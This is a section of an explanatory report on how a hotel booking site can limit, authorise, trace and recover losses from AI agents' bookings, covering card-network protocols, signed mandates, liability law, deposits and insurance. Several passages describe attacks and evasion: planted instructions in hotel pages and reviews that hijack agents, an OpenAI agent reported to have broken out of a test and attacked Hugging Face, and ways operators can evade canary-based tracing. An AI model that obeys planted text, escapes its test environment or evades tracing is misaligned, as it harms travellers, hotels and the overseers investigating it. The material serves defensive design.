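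| Holding a room | Hold a room for an account or in a temporary reservation | One room per traveller for 30 minutes; 100 open holds per operator, with at most two at any one hotel | Never |
| Paying | Pay for a refundable room that fits the delegation token | €500 per booking; two rooms per night on one card; 500 bookings a day per operator | For non-refundable rooms and anything above €500 |
| Cancelling | Cancel a booking it made itself, if the refund is full | Three cancellations a day per traveller | For all other bookings, and whenever money is lost |
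| Changing account details | Fill in the form | Changes to email addresses and payout accounts take effect after 48 hours; no refunds in the meantime | Always |

The limit on holds is based on the site's normal traffic. An operator with 5,000 bookings a month makes about seven an hour. If agents hold ten rooms for each one they book, and each hold lasts half an hour, about 35 holds are open at a time, so a limit of 100 is generous. A reseller with forty accounts could still hold forty rooms, but not in the same hotel, which makes the scheme less attractive. Without the limit per card, the reseller could book refundable rooms and keep them for weeks.

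Payments have further safeguards, including signed mandates that show a bank what an agent may spend. Whether the site should also ask travellers to confirm bookings depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose, as before, that a confirmation costs €1 per booking and lets travellers correct half of the mistakes, and that the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong. Confirmations then correct one booking in 100. On a non-refundable room, each correction avoids a €200 loss and earns the site its usual €20, so confirmations are worth €2.20 per booking, more than they cost. On a refundable room, the site recovers 80% of the loss anyway, so confirmations are worth only €0.60 per booking, less than they cost.

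The site may not recognise a local agent, so it can't be sure when to apply these rules. It would do better to ask only the visitors its detector flags to confirm non-refundable rooms than to ask everyone. If people get only 0.5% of their bookings wrong, asking a person to confirm costs €1 and saves €0.55 on average. With the detector described earlier, five flags in six are correct, so confirmations would save about €1.90 per flagged booking.

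The rule for account details should apply to everyone, flagged or not. Few people change their email address often enough to mind a prompt on their phone, and the prompt also stops a thief who has only a stolen password.

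## How are purchases by agents authorised, and who pays when one is disputed?

Under the booking site's policy, an agent can pay for some rooms without asking the traveller again. If the agent books the wrong night and the traveller refuses to pay, the card networks' rules largely determine who loses the money. Those rules assume that a person chose the purchase.

### Card payments and chargebacks

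When a customer pays online, the site's payment processor sends the card details and the amount through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves the payment, sometimes after asking the customer to confirm it in an app. The money reaches the site's bank later.

A chargeback reverses the payment. The customer complains to the card issuer, which files a dispute under a reason code, such as fraud. The site can accept the loss or send evidence. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* describes an informal first stage for Mastercard disputes, in which the site can offer a refund or provide evidence. If the site doesn't respond, the formal procedure begins.

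The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, divides ordinary disputes into criminal fraud, mistakes by the shop, and buyer's remorse. An agent's mistake, such as booking a hotel room for the wrong night, fits none of these, because the traveller gave the agent the card, the site supplied the room the agent ordered, and the traveller never wanted that room. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The site's records likewise show an order for 13 March, but not whether the traveller asked for the 12th.

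### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol helps a site recognise agents that Visa has approved. It adds payment details to Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signing requests:

1. The operator registers its agent with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory.
2. The operator's software signs each request and adds a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
3. The agent can attach an identity token, issued by Visa, that tells the site which customer it is shopping for.
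4. At checkout, the agent sends a signed "payment container". For an ordinary payment form, this includes a hash of the card details, which the site compares with a hash of what the agent typed into the form.

The operator signs the requests and the container, and Visa vouches for the customer's identity. The customer doesn't sign anything in these steps.

A site can check the signatures itself or have a company such as Cloudflare do it. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists Cloudflare's checks, which include whether the signature has expired and whether its nonce has been used before. Cloudflare does not make the nonce check for ordinary Web Bot Auth requests.

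If the site keeps these records, it can later show which registered agent placed the order, for which customer and with which card. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the signature shows that a request is authentic and unaltered, but the agent could still have booked the wrong night.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Agent Pay works much the same way. The agent signs its payment data with the same key and nonce as its web request, so a thief can't attach the payment to a different request. Mastercard's guide *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* tells shops to reject a payment if the nonces differ, the signature fails or the card details don't match their hash.

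Agents aren't allowed to use cards that a customer has saved with a shop, even after logging in to the customer's account. They have to pay with an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number that lets the issuer see that an agent is paying. This helps the issuer assess the risk, but the booking site, whose customers have saved cards, has to do extra work to accept the tokens at checkout. The site also can't enforce the rule against a local agent it doesn't recognise, because that agent can click "pay with saved card" as the traveller would.

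In its guide, Mastercard expects disputes in which the customer says "That's not what I meant". It advises shops to keep the agent's identity, the customer's identity token, the agent's searches and a record of what the customer asked for. The searches would show that the agent looked for rooms on 13 March, which nobody disputes. The record of the request is more useful, but if the agent supplies it, it may contain the agent's misunderstanding.

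Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide better evidence. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party summary, lists three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The issuer | The link between the customer and the card | About a year |
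| Intent | The customer | What the agent may buy | About 15 minutes, or 1 to 30 days if the agent works alone |
| Action | The agent, if it works alone | What the agent did | Not stated |

Mastercard published the specification in March 2026 and planned to build it into Agent Pay within months. The specification is still a draft (version 0.1), so a shop can't assume that every Agent Pay purchase comes with such a record.

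### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also relies on signed permissions, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or "closed", authorising one particular purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how this works when the traveller is away:

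1. The agent drafts two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by an AI model, shows the limits to the traveller, who approves them.
2. The agent finds a room, and the booking site sends it a signed offer with the details and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, which include a hash of that offer.
4. The credential provider, a company that supplies the payment details, checks the payment against the traveller's limits and releases the details.
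5. The site checks the room against the traveller's limits and makes sure the hash matches its offer.
6. The site takes the payment and issues a receipt for the booking. Its payment processor issues one for the payment.

The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the secret key. Here are simplified mandates for a wrong booking, with invented details:

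```
OPEN (approved by the traveller)
  room:      double, Lisbon, night of 12 March
  payment:   at most 200 USD
  agent key: Kx7fQ2
  expires:   2026-12-06 10:00 UTC

CLOSED (signed by the agent)
  room:      double, Lisbon, night of 13 March
  payment:   200 USD to hotels.example
  offer:     5d0a91
```

The price is within the limit but the date is wrong, so the site must refuse the booking and return an error.

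A traveller who is present can approve the final offer directly, and according to AP2, an ordinary checkout page can then often replace the mandates. A small hotel could therefore have the agent fill the basket and send the traveller a link to pay.

Splitting the permission in two also protects the traveller's privacy. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. A booking site that uses a separate processor therefore doesn't need to see that the traveller would pay $200.

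The split complicates disputes, though. The site and the agent can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The payment mandate and its receipt can come from the agent, the credential provider, the network or the payment processor. AP2 specifies how to check that the two halves belong together, but not how long to keep them, how to retrieve them or how to resolve the dispute. The booking site should at least keep the checkout mandate and its receipt.

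An agent could use the same open mandate at two booking sites. AP2 forbids this unless the first site has rejected the purchase, but neither site can see what the other has accepted. The credential provider is better placed to notice a second payment.

### One wrong night under three arrangements

A traveller asks an agent to book a room for 12 March at no more than $200. The agent books a non-refundable $200 room for 13 March. The traveller notices a week later and asks the bank for the money back.

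| Arrangement | What the site can show | What the published rules say |
|---|---|---|
| Shared card number | Someone with the card details ordered 13 March | The site pays unless it wins the dispute |
| Recognised agent, no mandate | A registered agent ordered 13 March for this customer | Ordinary dispute rules apply; Visa also makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions |
| Mandate for 12 March, up to $200 | The traveller allowed only 12 March | The site must refuse the booking; AP2 doesn't say who pays if it accepts |

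When a customer shares a card number with an agent, the agent types it into the payment form, and the bank sees an ordinary online purchase. Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for shops, says such disputes follow the usual rules for purchases without a physical card. The shop loses by default, although some authenticated payments shift fraud losses to the bank that issued the card. The shop can defend itself by showing that the order came from the customer's own account and that it emailed a confirmation. According to PYMNTS, credit and debit cards give customers different grounds for a dispute.

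**Recognised agent without a mandate.** The site can now answer a traveller who claims that a stranger used the card, but still not one who admits using the agent and says it booked the wrong night. The rules that shift fraud losses to the card issuer don't clearly help in the second case, because a mistaken booking isn't fraud.

Visa's rules say more about this case than Mastercard's. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. Read literally, the October rules leave the traveller with the $200 loss. But they set no procedure for disputes about agents, so it is unclear how a bank would apply them to the traveller's complaint. Mastercard's guide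 says that existing chargeback rules apply but aren't fully adequate for agents, and that shops can't make customers waive their right to dispute a purchase.

If the site checks the date against the signed mandate, it refuses the booking and nobody loses $200. If it skips the check, the records show that it accepted a booking the traveller hadn't allowed. The site would then have a weak case, although AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss.

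This arrangement also requires a limit on the date of the stay that both the agent's and the travel site's software can read. Legal Context Protocol lists Verifiable Intent's limits as covering amounts, types of shop, places and "validity windows". A validity window restricts when the agent may buy, but not which night it may book. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, so travel sites and agent makers could agree on one for the date of a stay.

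### Where the rules are silent

None of these rules makes the agent's operator pay, even though it made the mistake possible. Chargeflow found no network rule that makes the agent platform liable. At the November panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Such a rule would give operators a reason to make fewer mistakes, but applying it would require evidence of what the instructions were.

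Technical standards don't settle who pays when a purchase is disputed. IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft unrelated to the anonymous tokens of the same name, says that agents can increasingly prove who they are, show their authority and pay, but that no specification in this family sets out who owes whom when the work is wrong. Governments haven't settled this either. The UK Treasury's consultation on agent payments closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

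Even good evidence may be hard to use in a dispute. According to TinyFish, a newsletter from a company that makes web agents, public dispute guides from Visa and Mastercard contain no reason code for agents, and dispute files have no field for a mandate. The booking site would probably have to attach the mandate as an ordinary document and explain it to the bank.

TinyFish also says that Visa's rules require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. This could be too short for hotels. If the period starts on the day of purchase, the confirmation for a room booked in October could be deleted before the guest arrives in March. The site should keep its copy until the stay is over and the time for disputes has passed.

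### American Express's promise

American Express has gone furthest in offering to pay. Its *The next generation of commerce* describes a planned protection for customers with US cards who use registered agents. If a purchase differs from what the customer authorised, the company would cover the full price and other reasonable charges. The customer would first have to try to return the purchase where possible, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated request. The company announced the protection in April, but its terms still describe it as a future benefit.

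In the Lisbon example, this would cover a traveller who authorised a booking for 12 March and received one for the 13th. Chargeflow notes that American Express hasn't said how it will treat the merchant, so the traveller may get the money back without the hotel knowing whether it can keep its payment.

The terms also allow American Express to reject claims about subjective requests, with "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the protection with an agent asked for a "quiet hotel room under $250" that books one next to a busy street. American Express may well be able to reject that claim, because "quiet" is about as hard to verify as "really nice". A traveller who asked for a room at least 200 metres from a main road would have a better claim.

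### How common are these purchases?

Agent payments still seemed rare in the spring of 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as "relatively limited" despite interest from technology companies and banks. Mastercard and Santander say the first live agent payment within a regulated European bank took place in March, The Paypers reported. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real shops. TinyFish counted more than 30 issuers taking part in live agent transactions, but only four merchants.

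Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have since released products to manage the risk from agents, and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying them. AP2 and Verifiable Intent have moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, according to its technology chief, Kaushik. But mandates are optional. In the August version of Google's shopping standard, UCP, they apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

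None of the card networks appears to have published a dispute rate for agent purchases. Particle News reports a Visa figure of about 106 million disputes, but this covers every kind of card purchase. The booking site can't tell from public figures whether recognised agents cause fewer disputes than people or unrecognised agents. It could find out by labelling the orders that agents place on its site and comparing them with similar bookings made by people.

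### What a signature does not prove

A valid mandate can still be wrong. Suppose the traveller asks for "the Friday night", which is 12 March, and the agent writes 13 March in the open mandate. The traveller glances at the screen and approves it with a fingerprint. The agent then books 13 March, and every check succeeds.

The mandate has made the traveller's position worse, because it gives the site proof it would otherwise lack that the traveller agreed to 13 March. American Express's protection probably wouldn't apply, because the purchase matches the authenticated request. Mandates therefore protect travellers from agents that exceed their limits, but can leave them with the loss when the limits are wrong.

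Stone (2026) makes a similar distinction in *ADRP*, a proposal for handling disputes between agents. Cryptography can prove that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions were what the user wanted.

AP2 is designed to catch such mistakes before the traveller signs. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent that will buy in the traveller's absence must first state its understanding of what to buy. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also require the traveller to return and confirm. These steps help only if the traveller reads the screen, and people often approve agents' requests without reading them. People might read a mandate screen more carefully because they would see it less often, but nobody seems to have tested this. An easy test would be to change the date on some of the screens and count how many people notice.

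Prompt injection can also affect a mandate before anyone signs it. The trusted surface that displays the limits must run on ordinary software, but the agent writes those limits. A hijacked agent could propose a $900 limit, and the traveller might approve it.

The traveller may not have signed at all. AP2 lets a site accept a mandate without a signature from the user's own credential if the agent's provider is on a list of trusted providers. In a dispute, the site would be relying on the operator's word that the traveller had approved the purchase, even though the operator may have made the mistake.

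The booking site can easily catch some of these errors by showing the day of the week next to the date when it asks the traveller to confirm. A wrong date is easier to notice when written as "Saturday 13 March" than as "13/03".

### Are mandates worth the trouble?

Suppose agents make 5,000 bookings a month on the site, and ten of them end in a dispute over a $200 room. Contesting each dispute costs $30 in staff time. If a mandate raises the site's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, the average return from contesting, after staff time, rises from $30 to $130, a gain of $1,000 a month over the ten disputes. But if the approval screen makes 1% of travellers give up, the site loses 50 bookings worth $20 each to it, which cancels the gain.

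With these invented numbers, better evidence alone may not save enough to pay for the system. Preventing wrong bookings could save much more. If the agents get 2% of bookings wrong and the mandates' limits stop a quarter of those, the site avoids 25 wrong bookings a month, which saves $5,000 at $200 each. It also avoids some disputes, each of which would count towards the ratios that Visa and Mastercard use to monitor shops. According to Chargeflow, disputes count even if a vendor's guarantee repays the shop.

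The saving depends on how many errors break a limit the traveller has set. A mandate for "a hotel in Lisbon, up to $200", with no dates, would have allowed the booking for the wrong night. The site would do best to start with non-refundable rooms, where a mistake costs the most, and to accept only mandates that specify the nights.

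## What recourse is there after an agent has caused harm?

A chargeback reverses one payment, but it doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake on other bookings or compensate a hotel whose room stood empty. Suppose an agent starts swapping the day and the month after its operator updates it, as in the earlier example. A few days later, hotels complain about guests who never came. The booking site has to stop the agent, save the evidence, find out who is responsible, reverse what it can and try to recover the rest of the money.

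### Stopping the agent

The site should disable only what it must to stop the harm. It already has most of the controls it needs, but no single control stops everything.

| What has gone wrong | What the site can switch off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a delegation token | That token | Tokens that the agent has already issued to other agents |
| A local agent misbehaves in a customer's session | All of the account's sessions | The same agent, once the customer signs in again |
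| One user of a hosted agent hoards rooms | That user's account | The same person with a new account |
| An update affects every copy of an agent | All bookings signed by that operator | Unsigned requests from the same agent |
| Planted text spreads from agent to agent | The agent channel | Agents on the ordinary pages |

If an operator brings 5,000 bookings a month, worth €8 each to the site, refusing them all costs the site about €1,300 a day. The date-swapping update costs up to €12,000 a day, so the site should refuse that operator's bookings at once. It can still let the agent search.

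Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately. If the service looks up every token in a database, a cancelled one fails on the next request. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster, but a cancelled token still works until it expires. The service can fix this by keeping a list of cancelled tokens and checking requests against it. If tokens last an hour, the list stays short because the service can delete each entry after an hour.

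These measures protect only the booking site. The agent can keep making the same mistake on other hotel sites until its operator stops it.

### Saving the evidence

The site should save its records before anyone starts correcting the bookings. Four things are easy to lose:

- **The operator's public key.** The operator may replace its key, and without the old one nobody can check the old signatures.
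- **The pages the agent saw.** If a hotel planted an instruction in its description, it can delete the text as soon as someone complains.
- **The permission.** This includes any delegation token or mandate, and what the traveller saw before approving the booking.
- **Exact times.** The operator has to find the same visit in its own records, among many others.

Prompt reporting matters because companies delete logs. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip. By then, a site that keeps its logs for 30 days would have deleted its logs of the tip.

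Bank of America is working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers can't trace funds that an agent has moved, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but add that some practices are much more mature than others.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

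If the agent signed its requests, the site's staff know which operator to contact. Otherwise, they may have only a network address and a browser fingerprint.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the service and the company that hosts the agent's AI model. The service sees what the agent did but not which account was behind it. The hosting company has logs linked to accounts but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected.

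Their solution is to plant a marker, called a canary, for the agent to read:

1. An investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive code like "RMA-7T4Q19" on a page that the agent will visit.
2. The agent's software sends the page's text to the AI model, so the code ends up in the model company's logs.
3. The investigator gives the code and a narrow time window to each AI company that takes part.
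4. The companies search their logs for that window. The one that finds the code can warn or suspend the account, or identify its owner through a legal process.

Any long enough piece of text can serve as the code if no other session in the window contains it. The booking number on a confirmation page would work, so the site could trace a booking afterwards even if it hadn't planned to.

In tests, the method recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response, as long as the code reached the model. Some agents shorten pages before the model reads them. When an AI model did the shortening, codes in the eight best positions still got through more than 60% of the time.

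A dishonest operator can delete anything that looks like a code, so for these cases Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose, layout and writing style. The investigator secretly picks five features from a longer list and rewrites the page to include them. The AI company then looks for sessions with at least three or four of the five.

| Test | Traced without evasion | Traced after the operator rephrased everything | Traced after the operator rewrote every listed feature | Innocent sessions that matched |
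|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The main weakness is the number of innocent sessions that match, shown in the last column. If 10,000 other sessions were active in the window, the web test would return about 1,060 innocent ones along with the right one. A stricter version that required six of the seven features would return 23 innocent sessions, but would miss the right one almost a quarter of the time. The investigator could run the strict test twice and keep only accounts that matched both times. That would leave almost no innocent accounts if the errors were independent, but they may not be, because an agent that reads similar pages every day could match by accident repeatedly.

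Evasion also has drawbacks for the operator. An operator that knew the whole method except the secret choice could discard every page that might be marked, but it would also discard 45.9% of ordinary web pages. In the hacking exercises, a filter that looked for planted codes reduced the agent's success rate from 46% to 9%.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, public web pages and their own hacking exercises, so nobody has yet shown that it works on an AI company's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method can't trace an agent whose model runs on its operator's own computers, a setup that a careful criminal would presumably choose.

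Even a correct match may not identify the user. If a travel start-up with thousands of customers pays for the model, the account belongs to the start-up, which then has to check its own records to find the user.

This kind of search intrudes less on privacy than requiring every agent to carry its owner's name, because the AI company runs the search itself and the investigator sees nothing from unrelated sessions. But the company has to keep logs that link what people's agents read to their accounts. Each search also scans the sessions of everyone active at the time, and the target isn't told. A shop could misuse the system to unmask a journalist whose agent was checking its prices, so Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised parties, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. They also want a person to review each match before anyone acts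 on it.

### Reporting incidents

The service should tell the operator what happened even if it has already solved its own problem. The operator may not know, because it doesn't see how its agent's actions affect other people. For an agent that runs on its user's computer, reports from services may be the only information anyone gets.

There is no standard way to send such a report. Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that some AI companies paid for reports of security flaws and a few civil society groups collected incidents, but no reporting system committed a company or government to respond. They propose one that would, and that would also accept reports from agents. AI companies should also report incidents to the organizations affected, since the Philadelphia police couldn't have looked for a tip they didn't know was false.

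A reporting system open to anyone would attract false reports. AI can write convincing complaints at almost no cost, and an attacker could send thousands to distract staff from a real incident. If staff receive 1,000 reports, of which 10 are genuine, and take ten minutes to read each one, they will spend about 167 hours reading them all. Chan and colleagues suggest linking reports to a verified identity, or at least to proof that a person sent them.

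Signed requests offer a faster way to filter reports. If the booking site attaches the agent's signed request to its report, the operator's software can immediately confirm that its agent visited the site at that time. Someone who has never had a visit from the agent can't produce such a request. The site could still lie about what the agent did. Reports about unsigned agents would also have to wait in the slower queue, a drawback because those agents are the hardest to monitor in other ways.

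Companies may also hesitate to report incidents that make them look bad. Aviation deals with this through confidential reports, which help the whole industry learn. But confidential reports don't make anyone accountable, and Chan and colleagues expect that accountability will require some government intervention.

### What can be undone?

A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social networks take down posts. On a booking site, whether an action can be rolled back depends mostly on what has happened since.

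| What the agent did | Can the site reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Held a room | Yes | Perhaps a lost sale, if the hotel was full |
| Booked the wrong night | Yes, before the stay | The hotel has to resell the room |
| Cancelled a trip | Only if nobody else has taken the room | The traveller may need another hotel |
| Posted a review with a planted instruction | Yes | Other agents may have obeyed it already |
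| Redirected a hotel's payout | Yes, until the money leaves | After that, the site depends on the bank |
| Sent a passport number to a stranger | No | The stranger still has it |

The last two rows are why the site should delay or prevent some actions instead of planning to reverse them.

The booking site also needs a legal right to reverse a transaction. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led it to carry out automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. The booking site should therefore state in its terms with both hotels and travellers when it may void an agent's booking.

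One such term could cover hijacking. Chan and colleagues suggest that two parties could agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. The booking site could void any booking that resulted from text a hotel had planted, and could check its saved copy of the page for such text.

Hotels may resist rollbacks because they can't plan around bookings that keep disappearing. Chan and colleagues say governments could encourage rollbacks if the benefits outweigh this disruption. They compare such a policy to the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

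### Does easy reversal make people careless?

If travellers can undo their agents' mistakes for free, they have less reason to check what the agents book, and operators have less reason to build agents that ask before booking. Economists call this moral hazard, because whoever provides the rollback bears the cost.

Rollbacks could make users less careful about what their agents do, but users would have to become much less careful for rollbacks to be a bad idea. Suppose 2% of a travel site's bookings are wrong and free cancellation reduces the cost of each wrong booking from €200 to €40. The average cost per booking falls from €4 to €0.80. It would return to €4 only if travellers became so careless that 10% of bookings were wrong.

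Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, so that people who want the right to reverse an action pay a fee in advance (a premium), the first part of each loss (a deductible) or a share of the loss (a co-payment).

A flat premium wouldn't make travellers more careful, because they pay the same whether or not they check. A large enough deductible could. Suppose a traveller values the time it takes to read a booking carefully at €0.50, and doing so catches half of the mistakes. If the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, checking prevents one mistake in 100 bookings, so it is worthwhile for the traveller only if the deductible is more than €50. A €20 deductible would annoy people without changing what they do. If the agent gets 10% wrong, any deductible above €10 would be enough.

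Charging the traveller also doesn't improve the agent. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on an agent's reliability, which would put pressure on the operator. The booking site could offer free cancellation to customers of any agent whose bookings need reversing less than 3% of the time, and require customers of other agents to confirm every booking. It would have to count no-shows as well as cancellations, because operators could otherwise improve their figures by discouraging customers from reporting mistakes. None of these schemes seems to have been tested with AI agents in a published trial.

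### Who is liable for a mistaken booking?

The usual starting point is that users are bound by the contracts their AI agents make. An agent isn't a legal person, so the law generally treats it as the user's tool.

US law had rules for contracts made by software before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The 1999 act's drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

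The act also lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system escape the contract if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A company can't remove this right in its terms.

This rule probably won't help a traveller whose agent booked the wrong night, because it covers an error "made by the individual" and here the agent made it. Even if a court extended the rule to agents' errors, a confirmation page would give the traveller, or at least the agent, a chance to correct the date. Such a page therefore helps protect the booking site legally as well as catch mistakes.

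The traveller's better argument is that the site should have noticed the mistake. Under general US contract law, a party can sometimes get out of a contract made by mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake. A site has reason to know if it holds a signed mandate for 12 March but accepts a booking for the 13th, or if it accepts a booking of 300 rooms for a family of four.

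The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template for national laws that a United Nations body adopted in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

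Courts may find it hard to decide what anyone knew when both sides use software. In the Quoine case, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the trading program. That made sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but the same question might have no useful answer for an AI agent, because nobody at OpenAI decides in advance which room an agent will book.

The service is responsible for its own software too. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the booking site's assistant tells a visiting agent that a room is refundable, the site should expect to honour that.

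The operator is the hardest to hold liable, although it is often best placed to prevent the mistake. The site usually has no contract with it, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they only entitle people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hotel couldn't claim for lost income from an empty room.

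The most prominent US ruling on agents in 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, was about access to a website, not who pays for an agent's mistake. Lawyers in the financial sector expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### Banks are putting the loss on customers

Banks have begun to address liability before the courts settle it. JPMorgan's finance chief and chief executive warned in October that customers who share their credentials with agents could bear the loss, EconoTimes reported. According to Albu, Bank of America told CNBC that it would limit agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

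Other banks changed their terms in November. Citi now treats everything an outside agent does in an account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). It adds that PNC and Citizens have also made changes. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November, telling customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

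Banks have some legal basis for leaving customers with losses caused by their AI agents. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under the US rule Regulation E, customers who share a password take on liability for how it is used. The rule normally limits a customer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers, to $50 if they quickly report a lost or stolen card or code. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login details to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this holds even when that person exceeds their instructions, as when a relative withdraws more than agreed. The customer is protected again only after telling the bank that the person no longer has permission.

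An agent that sends $500 instead of $50 looks much like the relative who exceeds the customer's permission. A hijacked agent is different because the customer never gave the thief access, and the commentary treats transfers by someone who got the details through fraud as unauthorised. US law also forbids banks to make customers waive these protections. Citi's clause about hacked agents therefore looks more open to challenge than its clause about agents that don't follow instructions. California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses to customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

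The booking site could write similar terms, and Regulation E doesn't apply when it sells a room. But terms only help decide who should pay. If a traveller refuses to pay €200, suing them would cost more than the room.

### Deposits and insurance

If a site takes a deposit in advance, it doesn't have to collect that money after an agent causes harm. Hotels do something similar when they take a card to guarantee a booking. A deposit for each room held also works against a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many accounts. At €10 a room, someone holding forty rooms has to put down €400 whether they use one account or forty.

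The site could also ask operators for a deposit. A reasonable amount is the most an agent could cost the site before anyone noticed a fault. To calculate this, the site would multiply the daily booking limit by the number of days it takes to detect a fault and the unrecovered loss per booking. The figures below assume that detection takes a week, the loss is €40 per booking, and tying up money costs 5% a year.

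| | Large operator | Developer with one small agent |
|---|---|---|
| Daily booking limit | 500 | 2 |
| Deposit | €140,000 | €560 |
| Yearly cost of the deposit | €7,000 | €28 |
| Bookings a year | 60,000 | 300 |
| Cost per booking | €0.12 | €0.09 |

A deposit that depends on the limit needn't shut out newcomers, as a flat deposit of €10,000 would, because the small developer pays no more per booking than the large operator. The weekly tests suggested earlier would also pay for themselves, since finding faults in two days instead of seven would reduce both deposits by more than two thirds.

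Somebody has to decide when a site may keep an operator's deposit. An operator such as OpenAI would be unwise to let a hotel site judge its own claims, so a neutral company should probably hold large deposits. A large operator might also refuse to pay a deposit, and a small site can't force it to.

Insurance would let an operator pay a regular premium instead of setting aside a large sum. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed badly. Such a policy would help a hotel only if the operator had bought one and the hotel had a valid claim against the operator. The second condition is the harder one to meet. The protection American Express has announced is simpler for customers because they don't have to prove that the operator was at fault.

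This insurance is difficult to price because insurers rely on past claims, and consumer agents are too new to have produced many. The losses can also come all at once. An agent that makes 5,000 bookings a month and gets 2% wrong causes about €4,000 of unrecovered losses in an ordinary month. If a faulty update made it swap dates for a week, that would add €16,800, and the same update would affect every other hotel site the insurer covers. An insurer would therefore probably want to limit the payout for each incident and see evidence of how the operator tests its updates.

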